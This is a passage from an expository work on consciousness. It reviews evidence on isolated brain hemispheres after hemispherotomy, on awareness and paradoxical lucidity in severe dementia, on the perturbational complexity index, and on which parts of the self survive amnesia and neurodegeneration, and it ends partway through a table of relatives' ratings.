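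Slow waves can also occur in people who are clearly conscious. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, have strong slow waves while awake. In people who sleepwalk, electrodes inside the brain have detected wake-like activity in small areas while the scalp recording looked like deep sleep. A scalp recording might miss a similar area in an isolated hemisphere.

The Wada test raises a further doubt about electrical measures when only one hemisphere has stopped working. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in measures of consciousness during anaesthesia of one hemisphere (Wada test)*, analysed recordings from seven patients. Behaviour seemed to change only in ways that depended on the injected hemisphere, but the power of the brain waves changed on both sides. The variety of the signals, which often falls when people lose consciousness, did not differ significantly between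 the hemispheres across the group, although it fell on the injected side in four individuals. Halder and colleagues suspect that activity spread through the corpus callosum without affecting how the other hemisphere worked. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum in a full hemispherotomy, so this problem should not explain Colombo's results, but measures that work for a whole brain may still be misleading when applied to a single hemisphere.

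### A network that survives isolation

Brain scans seem at first to support the opposite conclusion. Functional MRI can show which areas tend to become more or less active together while a person rests. One such group, the default-mode network, becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about the future. It includes areas at the front and back of the brain's inner surface and another in the parietal lobe.

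Blauwblomme and colleagues scanned two boys, MA and a younger child, JJ, about three years after right-sided hemispherotomies. Activity in the two hemispheres was almost uncorrelated, at 0.09 and 0.03, compared with a median of 0.50 or higher in healthy children of similar ages. But each isolated hemisphere still had the default-mode network and five other networks, despite low blood flow.

They then used a computer program to compare MA's hemispheres with brain scans from adults with severe brain injuries. The program estimated how likely each hemisphere was to belong to someone in a minimally conscious state rather than a vegetative state. People in a minimally conscious state show some signs of awareness but cannot communicate reliably. The estimated probability was 0.96 for the connected hemisphere and 0.65 for the isolated one.

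Blauwblomme and colleagues interpret the lower number as a sign of less consciousness, but acknowledge that the result is at most suggestive. The program had only two categories, and neither suited a teenager at high school. Even 0.65 favours the minimally conscious category. MA's injuries were also quite different from those of the adults whose scans were used to train the program, and no other patient took this test.

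Their scans also show how the shared circulation can mislead researchers. JJ's isolated hemisphere seemed connected to the cerebellum, which should have been impossible after the operation. The apparent connection disappeared when they removed a signal from a large vein. Bayne and colleagues mention an earlier scan of the nine-year-old boy, which showed activity during a task in the left hemisphere that surgeons had disconnected. Nobody has explained this activity, and researchers would need to rule out blood flow, among other possibilities, before concluding that the hemisphere was taking part.

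Bauer and colleagues studied a larger group of 26 patients and 24 healthy people, but they could examine the default-mode network in only eight isolated hemispheres because the damage in the others overlapped too much with the areas they needed. They chose a region at the back of the network and looked for areas whose activity rose and fell with that region's.

In the eight isolated hemispheres, activity there was still positively correlated with activity in the front part of the network, and these correlations did not differ significantly from those in healthy people. With only eight patients, though, a real difference could have been missed. In a healthy brain, certain other areas become less active when the default-mode network becomes more active, but this negative correlation was much weaker in parts of the isolated hemispheres.

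Signals from the connected hemisphere could have leaked into the scans near the midline, where the hemispheres lie close together. But leakage should also have made the hemispheres' activity look correlated, and Bauer and colleagues found no significant correlation. Two of the patients had also been scanned before surgery. In both, a single network had become two separate ones after the operation, although five months later one patient's isolated hemisphere lacked the link to the front.

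### How both findings can be true

Bauer and colleagues consider the default-mode network necessary but not sufficient for consciousness. Its presence in the isolated hemisphere would therefore be consistent with experience but would not prove it. They add that if the isolated hemisphere is conscious, the loss of negative correlations suggests a lower level of consciousness than in ordinary wakefulness.

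Colombo and colleagues point out that the default-mode network can also persist in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in coma. An isolated hemisphere could therefore have this network and slow waves like those of deep sleep at the same time. The two groups also used different measures: Colombo and colleagues studied electrical waves that repeat between about once every two seconds and 20 times a second, whereas Bauer and colleagues studied changes in blood oxygen that take between about 12 seconds and two minutes. Areas can produce slow waves from second to second while their overall activity rises and falls together over much longer periods. Hemispherotomy can leave many of the fibres within the hemisphere intact, so it is not surprising that some areas remain coordinated.

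Researchers still disagree about whether the network survives anaesthesia. Bauer and colleagues cite studies in which it broke down when people lost consciousness under propofol or ketamine, while Colombo and colleagues cite others in which it survived. The findings may differ partly because connections can weaken without disappearing, and because the drug and the dose matter. Ketamine is also a poor example of unconsciousness, since people who do not respond under it may be having vivid dreams. If the network breaks down during those dreams, an intact network can't be necessary for experience. Psychedelic drugs raise the same problem, because they can disrupt the network during intense experiences.

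The slow waves are therefore better evidence than the network, and they make it more likely that the isolated hemisphere has little or no experience. But nobody has published both kinds of measurement from the same isolated hemispheres. Bauer and colleagues propose stimulating the isolated cortex and measuring how complex its response is, to test whether its parts can still interact as they do in a conscious brain. Stimulation is risky, however, because the cortex is prone to seizures. For patients whose smell fibres survive, Colombo and colleagues suggest the gentler test of checking whether the isolated cortex responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar odours. A difference would show that it can still recognise a smell, though perhaps without awareness, as G.K.'s brain recognised faces he said he had not seen.

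## Awareness in late-stage dementia

Alzheimer's disease, the most common cause of dementia, damages much of the brain over many years, and nobody can say exactly when a particular ability was lost. Surgery to disconnect a hemisphere, by contrast, affects known tissue on a known date. In the last stage of Alzheimer's, a person may hardly speak or move. But her eyes, ears and skin still send signals to her cortex, and her brainstem still wakes it, so observers have more evidence than they do with an isolated hemisphere.

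### How the disease spreads

According to *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer’s Disease and Other Dementias* (2021), Alzheimer’s usually starts in the entorhinal cortex, an area on the inner side of the temporal lobe that exchanges signals with the hippocampus. It spreads to the hippocampus and the amygdala, which is important for emotion, then to the rear of the temporal lobe and the parietal lobe, and eventually throughout the cortex. The process may begin about 20 years before the first symptoms. In 1991 Heiko and Eva Braak examined autopsied brains and found that tangles of the protein tau reach the primary sensory and motor areas last.

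The symptoms follow roughly the same order. People first forget recent events. They have trouble finding words, and later have trouble judging where things are, reading and carrying out practised movements. They can no longer manage money or medicines, and then can't wash, dress or feed themselves without help. Agitation, delusions, broken sleep and an unsteady walk often come later. In the final stage, people gradually lose speech and movement.

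People lose abilities in different orders. In posterior cortical atrophy, which tends to begin at a younger age, visual perception deteriorates first and memory loss is less prominent.

All this makes it hard to link a lost ability to damage in a particular part of the brain. In the three-part toy system, Alzheimer's disease would weaken A, B and C together. When F failed, nobody could tell whether C had stopped working, whether both A and B had, or whether all three were still working but too weakly. The disease also lacks the clear before and after of a stroke. Patients are usually old, and deafness, an infection, depression or a sedative can make them seem worse than the disease has made them.

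Huntley and colleagues (2021) suggest that the disease could still serve as a "complex but consistent" lesion study for testing theories of consciousness. The consistency is doubtful, since they also point out that the location, extent and order of the damage differ between patients. Unawareness of the illness tends to accompany damage to certain areas, including parts of the prefrontal and cingulate cortex, but almost all the evidence for this comes from people with mild or moderate disease.

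### Knowing about the illness

A woman with dementia may be awake but not notice her surroundings, notice them but not recognise herself in a mirror, or recognise herself but not know that she is ill. O'Shaughnessy, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness in severe Alzheimer’s disease*, reviewed research on what awareness remains in the severe stage. They found only 21 studies, with a median of 11 participants, and rated nine as high quality.

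To measure awareness of the illness, researchers usually ask the patient and a carer the same questions about what the patient can do. If the patient rates her abilities much higher than the carer does, the researchers conclude that she is unaware of her deficits. In one study using this method, 10% of people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 57% of those with severe disease were unaware. Huntley and colleagues cite a figure of up to 80% for people with the disease in general.

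The method assumes that the carer is right, and it leaves out anyone who can no longer answer. Dropouts can also distort the results. In a two-year study, people with moderately severe disease seemed to become more aware, but probably only because the worst affected had left the study.

Some people with severe dementia know that something is wrong. In one study, patients told nurses that they found speaking difficult and struggled for words. Their speech was muddled, and listeners could follow it only if they took the time. In another study, patients knew what they could no longer do but could not explain why.

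Huntley and colleagues describe two ways in which the disease might make people unaware of their impairments. A person may notice each failure but soon forget it, and so still believe they can cook or drive. Or they may not notice mistakes even as they make them, because the disease has damaged their ability to monitor what they are doing. Some people with mild disease can judge how well they are doing on a current task but still misjudge their abilities in general, which fits the first explanation. Such forgetting differs from denial of paralysis, in which patients may believe they have just raised an arm that did not move.

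### Recognising oneself

Researchers have tested people with severe dementia using a method borrowed from work on chimpanzees. They put a mark on the person's face and see whether she notices it in a mirror. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues report that people with severe disease generally do worse than people with moderate disease, though in one study the moderately severe group did better than the moderate group. When researchers showed people videos of themselves, everyone with moderate disease recognised themselves, but only one person with more advanced disease did. All of them said they saw a face, so poor eyesight probably doesn't explain the failures.

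Failing a self-recognition test is weak evidence that someone has no sense of self. A woman who pictures herself as she looked forty years ago has good reason not to recognise the old woman in the mirror. People with severe dementia still use "I" and "me" correctly in conversation. In another study, patients could recognise themselves when researchers provided cues such as name tags, but not after the researchers removed them. These remaining abilities don't show how much of a person's identity survives.

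### Pain, music and voices

There is better evidence that people in the severe stage are aware of their surroundings. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found nine studies of whether they respond to what they see, hear and feel, and eight suggested that they do. Patients' faces changed and their hearts beat faster when researchers stretched the patients' limbs or did something else unpleasant. Their faces relaxed and their pulse and breathing slowed when they sat in a rocking chair. Their bodily response to pain was weaker than that of people with milder dementia, but the researchers thought this was because the disease had damaged the nerves that control heart rate, not because the patients felt less pain.

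A faster pulse in response to pain is weak evidence of experience, since unconscious people can also have reflex responses to pain. Giulio Lancioni and colleagues gave patients a hand-held switch that controlled music, and some used it to keep the music playing. This is stronger evidence, because the patient has to act to get something she seems to want. But people with Alzheimer's disease can learn motor skills without knowing it, so pressing the switch might become a habit.

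Only one study suggested a lack of awareness. It took place at mealtimes, when patients often seemed not to notice food in their mouths. They may have been unaware of the food, but they may also have disliked it or not been hungry.

Familiar voices are less well studied. Some care homes play residents recordings of a relative talking to them. In 2017 Iosief Abraha and colleagues found only three trials of this, with 144 participants in total, and judged the evidence too poor to support a conclusion. The trials mainly measured whether the recordings calmed people. A recording might calm someone because she recognises her daughter, or because any gentle voice is soothing. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare recordings of the relative and of a stranger reading the same words.

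Much of this research depends on reading patients' facial expressions, which observers do unreliably. When one team interpreted the same expressions with two methods, the results agreed only 48% of the time. In another study, relatives saw more interest and joy in patients' faces, while nursing assistants saw more anger. Both may have been right, since patients can react differently to a relative's visit than to being washed by an assistant.

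### Wakefulness, setting and carers

Drowsy people notice less, and Alzheimer's disease disturbs sleep early on. Huntley and colleagues report disrupted daily rhythms in 25% to 40% of people with mild to moderate disease, which worsen as the disease progresses. Tau also appears early in the brainstem, where several arousal systems begin. A resident who dozes through an afternoon test might have done much better in the morning.

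O'Shaughnessy and colleagues cite evidence that people with severe dementia withdraw when a room is too noisy or when nothing is going on. Carers may then assume that a resident is unaware and talk to her less, which gives her fewer chances to show that she is aware.

Linda Clare and colleagues developed an observational scale, AwareCare, to help care staff notice signs of awareness in people with late-stage dementia. Staff watch a resident's eyes, face, posture and movements and record how she responds when something happens nearby or someone speaks to her or touches her. In a small randomised trial, relatives rated residents' quality of life higher after staff had learned to use the scale, and staff felt they understood the residents better. The trial did not show whether residents had become more aware or the people around them had become better at noticing signs of awareness.

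In severe dementia, a person who can respond may not do so because of the time of day, the room or the carer. This affects every estimate of awareness, so studies are more likely to underestimate what people can notice than to overestimate it, except where observers read feelings into an ambiguous facial expression.

### Is Alzheimer's disease a disorder of consciousness?

Doctors usually reserve the term "disorder of consciousness" for coma, the vegetative state and similar conditions. Huntley and colleagues argue that Alzheimer's disease belongs with them. Early in the disease, patients become less aware of their illness and less able to relive past events or tell real events from imagined ones. Their arousal is also impaired. The disease damages networks linked to consciousness, including the default-mode network and the frontal and parietal areas that are central to global workspace theory.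 Huntley and colleagues add that patients and families are most distressed by the change in how the person experiences herself and others, rather than by memory loss itself.

Much of Huntley and colleagues' case concerns the contents of consciousness. Someone who can't relive her wedding has lost a kind of experience, but a toothache may hurt her as much as ever. Neglect also removes contents, but neurologists don't class it with coma. If the term covers every disease that changes what people can experience, doctors can no longer use it to tell whether a patient's overall state has changed. Huntley and colleagues could reply that they include contents deliberately, which would make the disagreement partly about how to use the term.

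Damage to the default-mode network is also weak evidence that a person experiences less, because the network can persist in coma and break down during intense psychedelic experiences. But the damage may well change how she thinks about herself.

The claim that consciousness as a whole declines is most plausible for the severe stage, which Huntley and colleagues admit is also the stage with the least evidence. *Preserved Consciousness in Alzheimer's Disease and Other Dementias* takes nearly the opposite view and stresses how much experience remains. But it uses "consciousness" and "cognitions" interchangeably, so it cannot help us understand the most important case, in which a person has largely lost the ability to think but may still feel.

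The label could also do harm, because a carer who hears that a resident has a disorder of consciousness may think of coma and stop talking to her. Huntley and colleagues hope instead that objective measurements will reveal awareness that carers have missed.

### The perturbational complexity index

One such measurement is the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, which Adenauer Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an expert review, explains that PCI is appealing for people with severe brain injuries because it tests how well areas of the cortex communicate without requiring the patient to see, hear, understand or move. In theory, it requires that the areas affect one another and that they do not all do the same thing. These requirements come from the same line of thought as integrated information theory, though PCI does not measure Φ.

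The original version works as follows:

1. A coil on the scalp produces a brief magnetic pulse, which makes neurons in the cortex beneath it fire.
2. Electrodes record the electrical response across the head. The researchers repeat the pulse many times and average the recordings, so that unrelated activity cancels out.
3. For each place and each moment after the pulse, a statistical test determines whether activity differs from what came before. The researchers write 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, which gives a grid of ones and zeros.
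4. A compression program, like those that shrink computer files, counts how many distinct patterns it needs to rebuild the grid.
5. The researchers adjust this count for the size of the grid and the proportion of ones.
6. They may repeat the procedure at other places on the scalp. *Thermodynamics of consciousness* notes that they typically keep the highest score.

If the grid has L cells, c is the number of distinct patterns and p is the proportion of ones, then

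PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H)

where H = −p log₂p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is close to 0 for a very repetitive grid and close to 1 for one that looks random. A response that stays in one spot produces a simple block of ones, which compresses well. A wave that is the same across the whole cortex also compresses well, because each row repeats the last. The score is high only if the response spreads and differs from place to place.

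PCI has worked well in other patients. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* cites a study in which it detected consciousness in 94% of 38 people in a minimally conscious state. In people in a vegetative state, the pulse often produces only a simple response near the coil.

### Three patients and six controls

Huntley, Bor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing awareness in severe Alzheimer’s disease*, were the first to try the method on people with severe Alzheimer's disease. They used a faster version, PCI-ST, which Renzo Comolatti and colleagues had published in 2019. Instead of compressing a grid, it breaks the averaged response into a few main components and counts how often each one moves from one level of activity to another. The score is

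PCI-ST = Σ (N_after − k × N_before)

Here N_after and N_before are the numbers of such changes after and before the pulse, k is a constant slightly above 1 that guards against counting noise, and the sum covers all the components. These scores can be far above 1, so they aren't comparable with scores on the original index.

Three patients scored between 16.5 and 22.7. Five of the six healthy older people scored between 34.4 and 44.6, and the sixth scored 13.2. Comolatti and colleagues had put the boundary between conscious and unconscious at about 21.25, so the patients' scores were close to it or somewhat below.

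The lowest score in the study came from a healthy, apparently conscious person. Huntley and colleagues suggest that this person may have briefly nodded off or that the pulse may not have produced a proper response. Either could just as easily have happened to a patient. If we shuffled the nine scores at random, the three patients would rank this low or lower about one time in twelve, which is too often to rule out chance.

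Atrophy is a more specific problem, because it moves the cortex away from the skull and a magnetic pulse weakens quickly with distance. A low score might then mean that the pulse hardly reached the cortex. Huntley and colleagues set the pulse's strength for each person based on how strong it had to be to make a muscle twitch. But the disease largely spares the motor cortex until late, so a pulse strong enough there may be too weak elsewhere. They also note that stimulating a damaged spot can give a false reading. Brain scans would have helped them aim the coil, but none of the three patients could tolerate one. They aimed it only at the top of the head, so they had no second site to make up for a bad one.

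The boundary of 21.25 is also uncertain here because it came from recordings with 19 electrodes, whereas Huntley and colleagues used 63. Even a high score would not have shown that a patient was aware of the room. People who are dreaming can score as high as people who are awake, so a patient with a high score might be hallucinating.

These results should therefore at most slightly lower estimates of how much people with severe dementia experience. They do show that the test is feasible. As of late 2026, the three patients appear to be the only people with severe Alzheimer's disease whose scores have been published.

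### Faces and a film

Huntley and colleagues also showed two of these patients pictures of faces among patterned masks. Healthy people consciously see a face shown for 200 milliseconds, but not one shown for 33. When they see the face, a negative voltage appears over the back of the head after about 200 milliseconds, and a positive one follows later. The two patients seemed to have the negative voltage but a smaller positive one.

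Some researchers think the earlier signal accompanies the experience and the later one accompanies access to it. If so, these patients may have seen the faces but been unable to make much use of what they saw, a combination that Block thinks is possible. Others think the earlier signal comes before any experience. C.W., the man with neglect, had a normal early brain response to faces he said he had not seen, so an early response to a face is not enough to show that someone experiences it. With only two patients, Huntley and colleagues did not attempt a statistical test.

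A fourth patient could not have magnetic stimulation because of a history of seizures. This patient instead watched a shortened Alfred Hitchcock television episode in a scanner, as did two healthy older people. In earlier research, activity in the frontal and parietal lobes had risen and fallen at the same moments in different viewers as the plot became more or less gripping. The patient had activity in the same networks, but its timing did not match anyone else's.

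The episode is about a small boy who carries a loaded revolver that he believes is a toy. It is frightening only to someone who remembers that the gun is loaded. A viewer who forgot this after a minute could see and hear every scene clearly, and enjoy some of them, but would have no reason to feel suspense when other people did. The mismatch between the patient and other viewers is good evidence that the patient didn't follow the plot as they did, but it is weak evidence about whether the patient experienced the film at all.

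### Paradoxical lucidity

Relatives and nurses have long described people with severe dementia who unexpectedly start to talk sensibly again, sometimes shortly before they die. After a 2018 workshop on the subject at the US National Institute on Aging, George Mashour and other participants defined paradoxical lucidity as unexpected, spontaneous and meaningful communication by someone assumed to have permanently lost the ability. When it happens close to death, it is also called terminal lucidity.

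The definition of paradoxical lucidity depends partly on what observers expect. A woman saying her son's name counts as paradoxical only if people had assumed she never would again. On the GeriPal podcast, the philosopher Andrew Peterson argued that the definition raises more questions than it answers.

The most dramatic evidence comes from volunteered accounts. Batthyány and Greyson (2021), in *Spontaneous Remission of Dementia Before Death*, collected 124 cases. Witnesses described a complete return of memory, orientation and speech in more than 80% of them, and most of the patients died within hours or days. But people are more likely to remember and report an astonishing recovery the day before a death than a clear half-hour at some other time. Batthyány and Greyson also cite studies of deaths in general, not only from dementia, which found such recoveries in only 6 of 338 deaths in a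 hospital and 6 of 100 in a hospice.

Volunteers' explanations can also be unreliable. *Circumstances, phenomenology and impacts of terminal lucidity in adults* (Woollacott, 2026) reports 68 responses to an online questionnaire, 35 of which met the criteria. In 30 of those 35, the witness rejected a change in the patient's condition or treatment as a possible cause of the lucidity and preferred a psychological, social or spiritual explanation. But a relative may not know about a change in treatment, such as a doctor stopping a sedative two days earlier.

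Surveys that ask about the whole illness find that few lucid episodes happen just before death. Kim, Griffin and colleagues (2021), in *Early Descriptions of Family Caregivers' Experiences With Unexpected Lucidity*, surveyed 538 current and former carers, 294 of whom had witnessed an episode. Most episodes lasted less than half an hour, and 10% occurred in the last week of life. Neuroscience News' *Lucid Episodes in Dementia Explored* describes later work by the same group on 279 episodes. In the most common type, the person lived for more than six months afterwards. The link with imminent death therefore seems to arise largely because people are more likely to tell stories about episodes that came shortly before a death.

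These carers were still relying on memory, and a larger sample does not solve that problem. The 5,940 observers in the national survey behind *Prevalence and Patterns of Unexpected Lucidity Among Deeply Forgetful Patients* (Levin, Bonhag and colleagues, 2026) also had to recall what they had seen.

### Watching for episodes as they happen

*LUCIDITY IN DEMENTIA* (Gilmore-Bykovskyi and Eldadah, 2022) describes six studies that the National Institute on Aging funded after the workshop. Some follow patients over time instead of asking about past episodes. In *A Multi-Site Prospective Study of Paradoxical Lucidity in Moderate to Severe Dementia*, Tollock, Leontovich and colleagues (2025) asked carers in New York to log episodes of lucidity. Of 151 patients, 93 had at least one apparent episode, for a total of 267. Patients were correctly oriented to events in about two-thirds of the episodes,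 recovered old memories in about a third, and regained lost practical abilities in more than a quarter.

Keeping a log reduces memory errors but not selection bias. Only 151 of the 1,405 eligible patients joined the study. More than half of the rest had declined, and families who had already seen something remarkable may have been more willing to take part. In the study, 62% of patients had an episode. The true rate among all eligible patients would be under 7% if none of the others had one, and about 96% if all of them did. The study also included people with moderate dementia, who have good and bad days anyway.

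Professionals who apply stricter standards find far fewer episodes. *Lucidity*, a 2026 review of families' and health workers' accounts, cites a study in which only 1 of 443 reported events met the criteria. Relatives may be too quick to count an event as lucid, but they also know the patient better. A nurse who hears a resident mumble "Rosie" may not know that Rosie was the resident's sister.

Recordings could help settle such disagreements. Andrea Gilmore-Bykovskyi's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison has filmed people with advanced dementia and shown the recordings to their families. In a follow-up announced in the university's *New Publication* (2026), the researchers used a statistical method to sort transcribed speech into groups, so that lucid moments might stand out without anyone labeling them first. This could reduce the influence of hope, but it would miss a person who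 squeezes a hand at the right moment and says nothing. NYU Langone Health's *Paradoxical Lucidity in Severe End-Stage Dementia* describes a plan to record video and brain waves together.

### What might cause it

Part of the explanation may be ordinary. The carers in Tollock and colleagues' study noticed episodes after music, anniversaries, emotional distress and changes in medication, including antihistamines. Many older antihistamines block acetylcholine, a neurotransmitter that Alzheimer's disease already depletes, so stopping one could plausibly clear someone's thinking. Infections can cause delirium on top of dementia, and the person improves as the infection clears. Music or strong emotion might briefly raise arousal enough for a damaged brain network to work.

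Another proposed explanation is a burst of activity in the dying brain. In 2013 Jimo Borjigin and colleagues found one in rats just after their hearts had stopped. Ten years later they found something similar in two of four comatose patients dying after doctors had withdrawn their ventilators. But none of the four woke up and spoke, and a burst in the last minutes can't explain an episode six months before death. The episodes probably don't share a single cause.

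### If some abilities were blocked

Suppose a woman who has not spoken for months names her daughter and asks about the dog. Some of the brain tissue that stored their names and produced speech must have survived the disease. Something must have been stopping that tissue from working, much as a lesion suppressed the cat's sight until a second lesion partly restored it. Her silence therefore does not show that the disease had destroyed those abilities.

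Lucid episodes do not establish that dementia is reversible, though some people draw that conclusion. Duke University School of Medicine's *When the Fog Lifts* includes the comment that dementia is "not irreversible", because these people evidently have their memories and "just couldn't access them". But naming a daughter requires only that her name has survived in memory, and names used for fifty years are likely to be among the last things lost. Dead neurons do not recover during a half-hour episode. A treatment might one day restore whatever the disease has only blocked, but nobody knows whether that is a large or small part of what people lose. The guests on GeriPal worry that an episode may give families false hope.

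These episodes also don't show what the woman experienced during the silent months. She may have been following conversations without being able to join in. She may have felt warmth, hunger and pain but understood little, or she may have had hardly any experience until her brain briefly worked better. Her sudden speech would surprise her family equally in each case.

What a patient with late-stage dementia talks about may help show whether she was aware of earlier events. If she mentions something that happened in the room the previous week, when she seemed oblivious, her brain must have taken it in at the time. If she talks only about the distant past, we learn much less, because the disease damages the hippocampus early and she could have experienced the whole week without storing any of it.

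## What happens to the self when memory and character go

Relatives of people with dementia sometimes say that the person they knew has gone, even though the patient still eats, talks and enjoys music. Whether they are right depends partly on what they mean by "the person". One woman may forget her wedding but remain as kind to her husband as ever, while another may remember it but treat him with contempt. Klein and Gangi conclude from a review of research on such patients that the self is a set of related systems that can work independently.

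Brain damage can separate at least five parts of the self: the sense of being a subject with a body, knowledge of one's own traits, memory of one's life, moral character, and recognition of one's own face. The sense of being a subject is the most basic. *Exploring Self-Consciousness From Self- and Other-Image Recognition in the Mirror* (Keromnes, Chokron and colleagues, 2019) describes a "minimal self", the feeling, before any reflection, that an experience is one's own. It goes with a sense of agency, the feeling of causing one's movements.

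The feeling that experiences are one's own can fail in people who still know a great deal about themselves. *Self, Me, or I?* (Fingelkurts and Fingelkurts, 2025) quotes a person with schizophrenia who says of their thoughts, emotions and actions that "none of them belong to me anymore". The person finds this painful, so someone is still having experiences, even though they no longer feel like that person's own.

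### Knowing your character without remembering your life

Psychologists distinguish episodic memory (memory of particular events) from semantic memory (knowledge of facts). A woman who calls herself stubborn may be remembering times she refused to give way, or she may know it as a fact. Healthy people can do both, so it is hard to tell which they are doing, but it is easier to tell in people with amnesia.

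Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom (1996), in *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient*, tested W.J., an 18-year-old student who had hit her head in a fall. She had forgotten the previous six or seven months, including her first term at college. The researchers read out 24 words and asked her to recall an event from the last six months for each one. She could not recall any, whereas healthy students recalled an event for 96% of the words.

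W.J. also rated how well 80 adjectives described her at college, and did so again four weeks later, when her memory had returned. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.74, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Two women who had not lost their memory were about as consistent (0.78). W.J. accepted 19 unflattering adjectives, including "boring", so she was not just choosing flattering ones. She may have relied partly on what she remembered of herself at school, but her description of her school self matched her later college ratings less closely (0.53).

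W.J. could still remember most of her life, but a motorcycle accident left K.C., whom Endel Tulving described in 1993, unable to recall a single event from his. K.C.'s judgments of his own traits still agreed with his mother's 73% of the time.

D.B., a 78-year-old man, lost many facts as well as events from memory after his heart stopped during a basketball game, depriving his brain of oxygen. *A Social–Cognitive Neuroscience Analysis of the Self* (Klein, Rozendal and Cosmides, 2002) reports that he thought British explorers had discovered America around 1812. He answered 42% of questions about the facts of his own life, compared with 92% for two healthy people of about his age. But his ratings of himself on 60 traits correlated with his daughter's ratings of him at 0.64, close to the 0.62 for the two healthy people and their children.

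When D.B. rated his daughter on the same 60 adjectives, his answers had a correlation of only 0.23 with her own, compared with 0.61 for the healthy parents. This counts against the explanation that questions about traits are just easier than questions about events. Klein and colleagues infer that the brain has some way of storing knowledge of one's own traits that can survive when much else is lost.

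Researchers have not found anyone who remembers their life but has no idea what they are like. So it remains possible that knowledge of one's own traits has no separate store, and survives the loss of other memories because people use it so often.

### A self-description that was out of date

K.R., a 76-year-old retired school counsellor, had severe Alzheimer's disease. She could not name a pencil, and she sometimes believed that her dead husband was alive. In *Preserved Knowledge of Self in a Case of Alzheimer's Dementia*, Klein, Cosmides and Costabile (2003) asked her twice, two weeks apart, whether each trait on a list described her. Her answers were very consistent (a correlation of 0.86), but they bore little relation to how her daughter (0.31) or her carer (−0.11) described her.

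The researchers then asked her daughter and son-in-law to describe K.R. as she had been before the illness. K.R.'s answers matched these descriptions much better, at 0.59 for her daughter's and 0.79 for her son-in-law's. Her family said that her personality had changed dramatically, but K.R. seemed unaware of the change and still described herself as she had been before the illness.

K.R. could also describe her daughter accurately (0.65), whereas D.B. could not describe his. But her ratings of her carer, whom she had known for two and a half years, hardly matched his ratings of himself (0.18), and her two attempts to describe him did not agree well with each other (0.34). Two healthy residents of the same home described him accurately. K.R. had evidently kept her old knowledge of people, including herself, but lost the ability to update it.

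K.R.'s two descriptions of the carer disagreed, which counts against the simpler explanation that she chose pleasant words for herself and her family remembered her fondly. If she had chosen pleasant words for everyone, the two descriptions should have agreed.

Losing episodic memory doesn't always prevent people from updating their view of themselves. Klein and colleagues cite K.C. as someone who could still do so, although he remembered no events at all. K.R.'s difficulty with updating self-knowledge may be common in Alzheimer's disease. *Sense of identity in advanced Alzheimer's dementia* (2013) reports on 16 people with mild to severe disease. Their sense of identity was broadly preserved and stayed consistent over two weeks, but they may not have been able to update what they knew about themselves.

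### A man without most of his insula

Some researchers have proposed that self-awareness depends particularly on the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and the medial prefrontal cortex. The insula is a fold of cortex hidden inside each side of the brain that processes signals from the body. The other two areas lie on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. If the proposal is right, someone who loses all three should lose much of their self-awareness.

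Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012), in *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage to the Insula*, tested this with R, a 57-year-old college graduate. In 1980 a herpes infection of the brain destroyed about 90% of his insula and 99% of his anterior cingulate cortex, along with the medial prefrontal cortex on the right and part of it on the left. He also lost the hippocampus on both sides and had severe amnesia, but his intelligence was normal.

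R passed the mirror test. An experimenter secretly put black eye shadow on his nose, and when he looked in a mirror fifteen minutes later, he wiped it off and said, "I wonder how that got there?" He then looked through 32 photographs, half of which included him at ages from 5 to 55. He picked himself out every time, even in those from decades he could not remember, and did so again the next day.

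R took two tests of his sense of agency. In one, he moved a box across a screen with a mouse while the computer took control part of the time. His ratings of how much control he had were indistinguishable from those of healthy people. In the other, he rated tickling by the experimenter as more intense than tickling himself, as people normally do. He knew who was tickling him, so the ratings alone could reflect what he expected to feel. But he also laughed and jerked when the experimenter tickled him and never when he tickled himself, and those reactions are harder to fake.

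R also had a stable view of his personality. When he answered a questionnaire twice, a year apart, his answers were slightly more consistent than those of healthy people. In an interview, the researchers asked what he would say if they told him he wasn't there. He replied, "I'd say you'd gone blind and deaf."

He did worse on some other tests. When the researchers cropped the photographs to remove his hair, clothes and surroundings, he recognised only 8 of 16 pictures of his own face, though he never mistook anyone else's face for his. He described himself as introverted, but his mother and sister considered him outgoing. His family said he had been more reserved before the illness, so his self-image, like K.R.'s, was probably out of date.

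R had no sense of smell but insisted he could smell normally. When blindfolded, he could not identify a lemon under his nose. Once he could see it, he said he could smell it, explaining that "sight makes things easier". He did know his memory was bad, but he underestimated how bad.

These failures have plausible causes outside the three areas. Damage to his temporal lobes could explain the trouble with cropped faces, and amnesia could explain the outdated self-image. But amnesia does not always prevent people from recognising themselves. *Persistence of Self in Individuals with Alzheimer's Disease* describes people with cognitive impairments who forgot within minutes that they had been photographed, but could still identify themselves in the instant photographs.

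R's case is strong evidence that an adult can have a sense of agency and a stable self-image with very little of the insula or anterior cingulate cortex. R had about thirty years to adapt before these tests, so these areas may still contribute to both in a healthy brain. A small part of his left insula also remained, although scans showed no sign that it worked normally. Philippi and colleagues think that self-awareness depends on wider networks that include the brainstem, the thalamus and areas at the back of the cortex. The infection largely spared these, so his case cannot show whether they are essential.

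### Character, as relatives see it

In the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia, a person's conduct often changes before their memory does. The disease damages the frontal and temporal lobes, and patients may become dishonest, tactless or indifferent to other people's feelings. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* reports that they often treat accidental harm as deliberate and attempted harm as acceptable.

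In *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied whether changes like these make patients seem like different people. They recruited 248 volunteers, mostly patients' spouses and partners, through online support groups. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a form of motor neurone disease that mainly affects movement.

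The volunteers answered four questions about the patient's identity and one about daily functioning. The average answers were:

| Question | Motor neurone disease | Alzheimer's disease | Frontotemporal dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you still know who the patient is? (1 to 5) | 4.59 | 3.77 | 3.41 |
| Is the patient the same person underneath? (1 to 5) | 4.22 | 3.37 | 2.99 |
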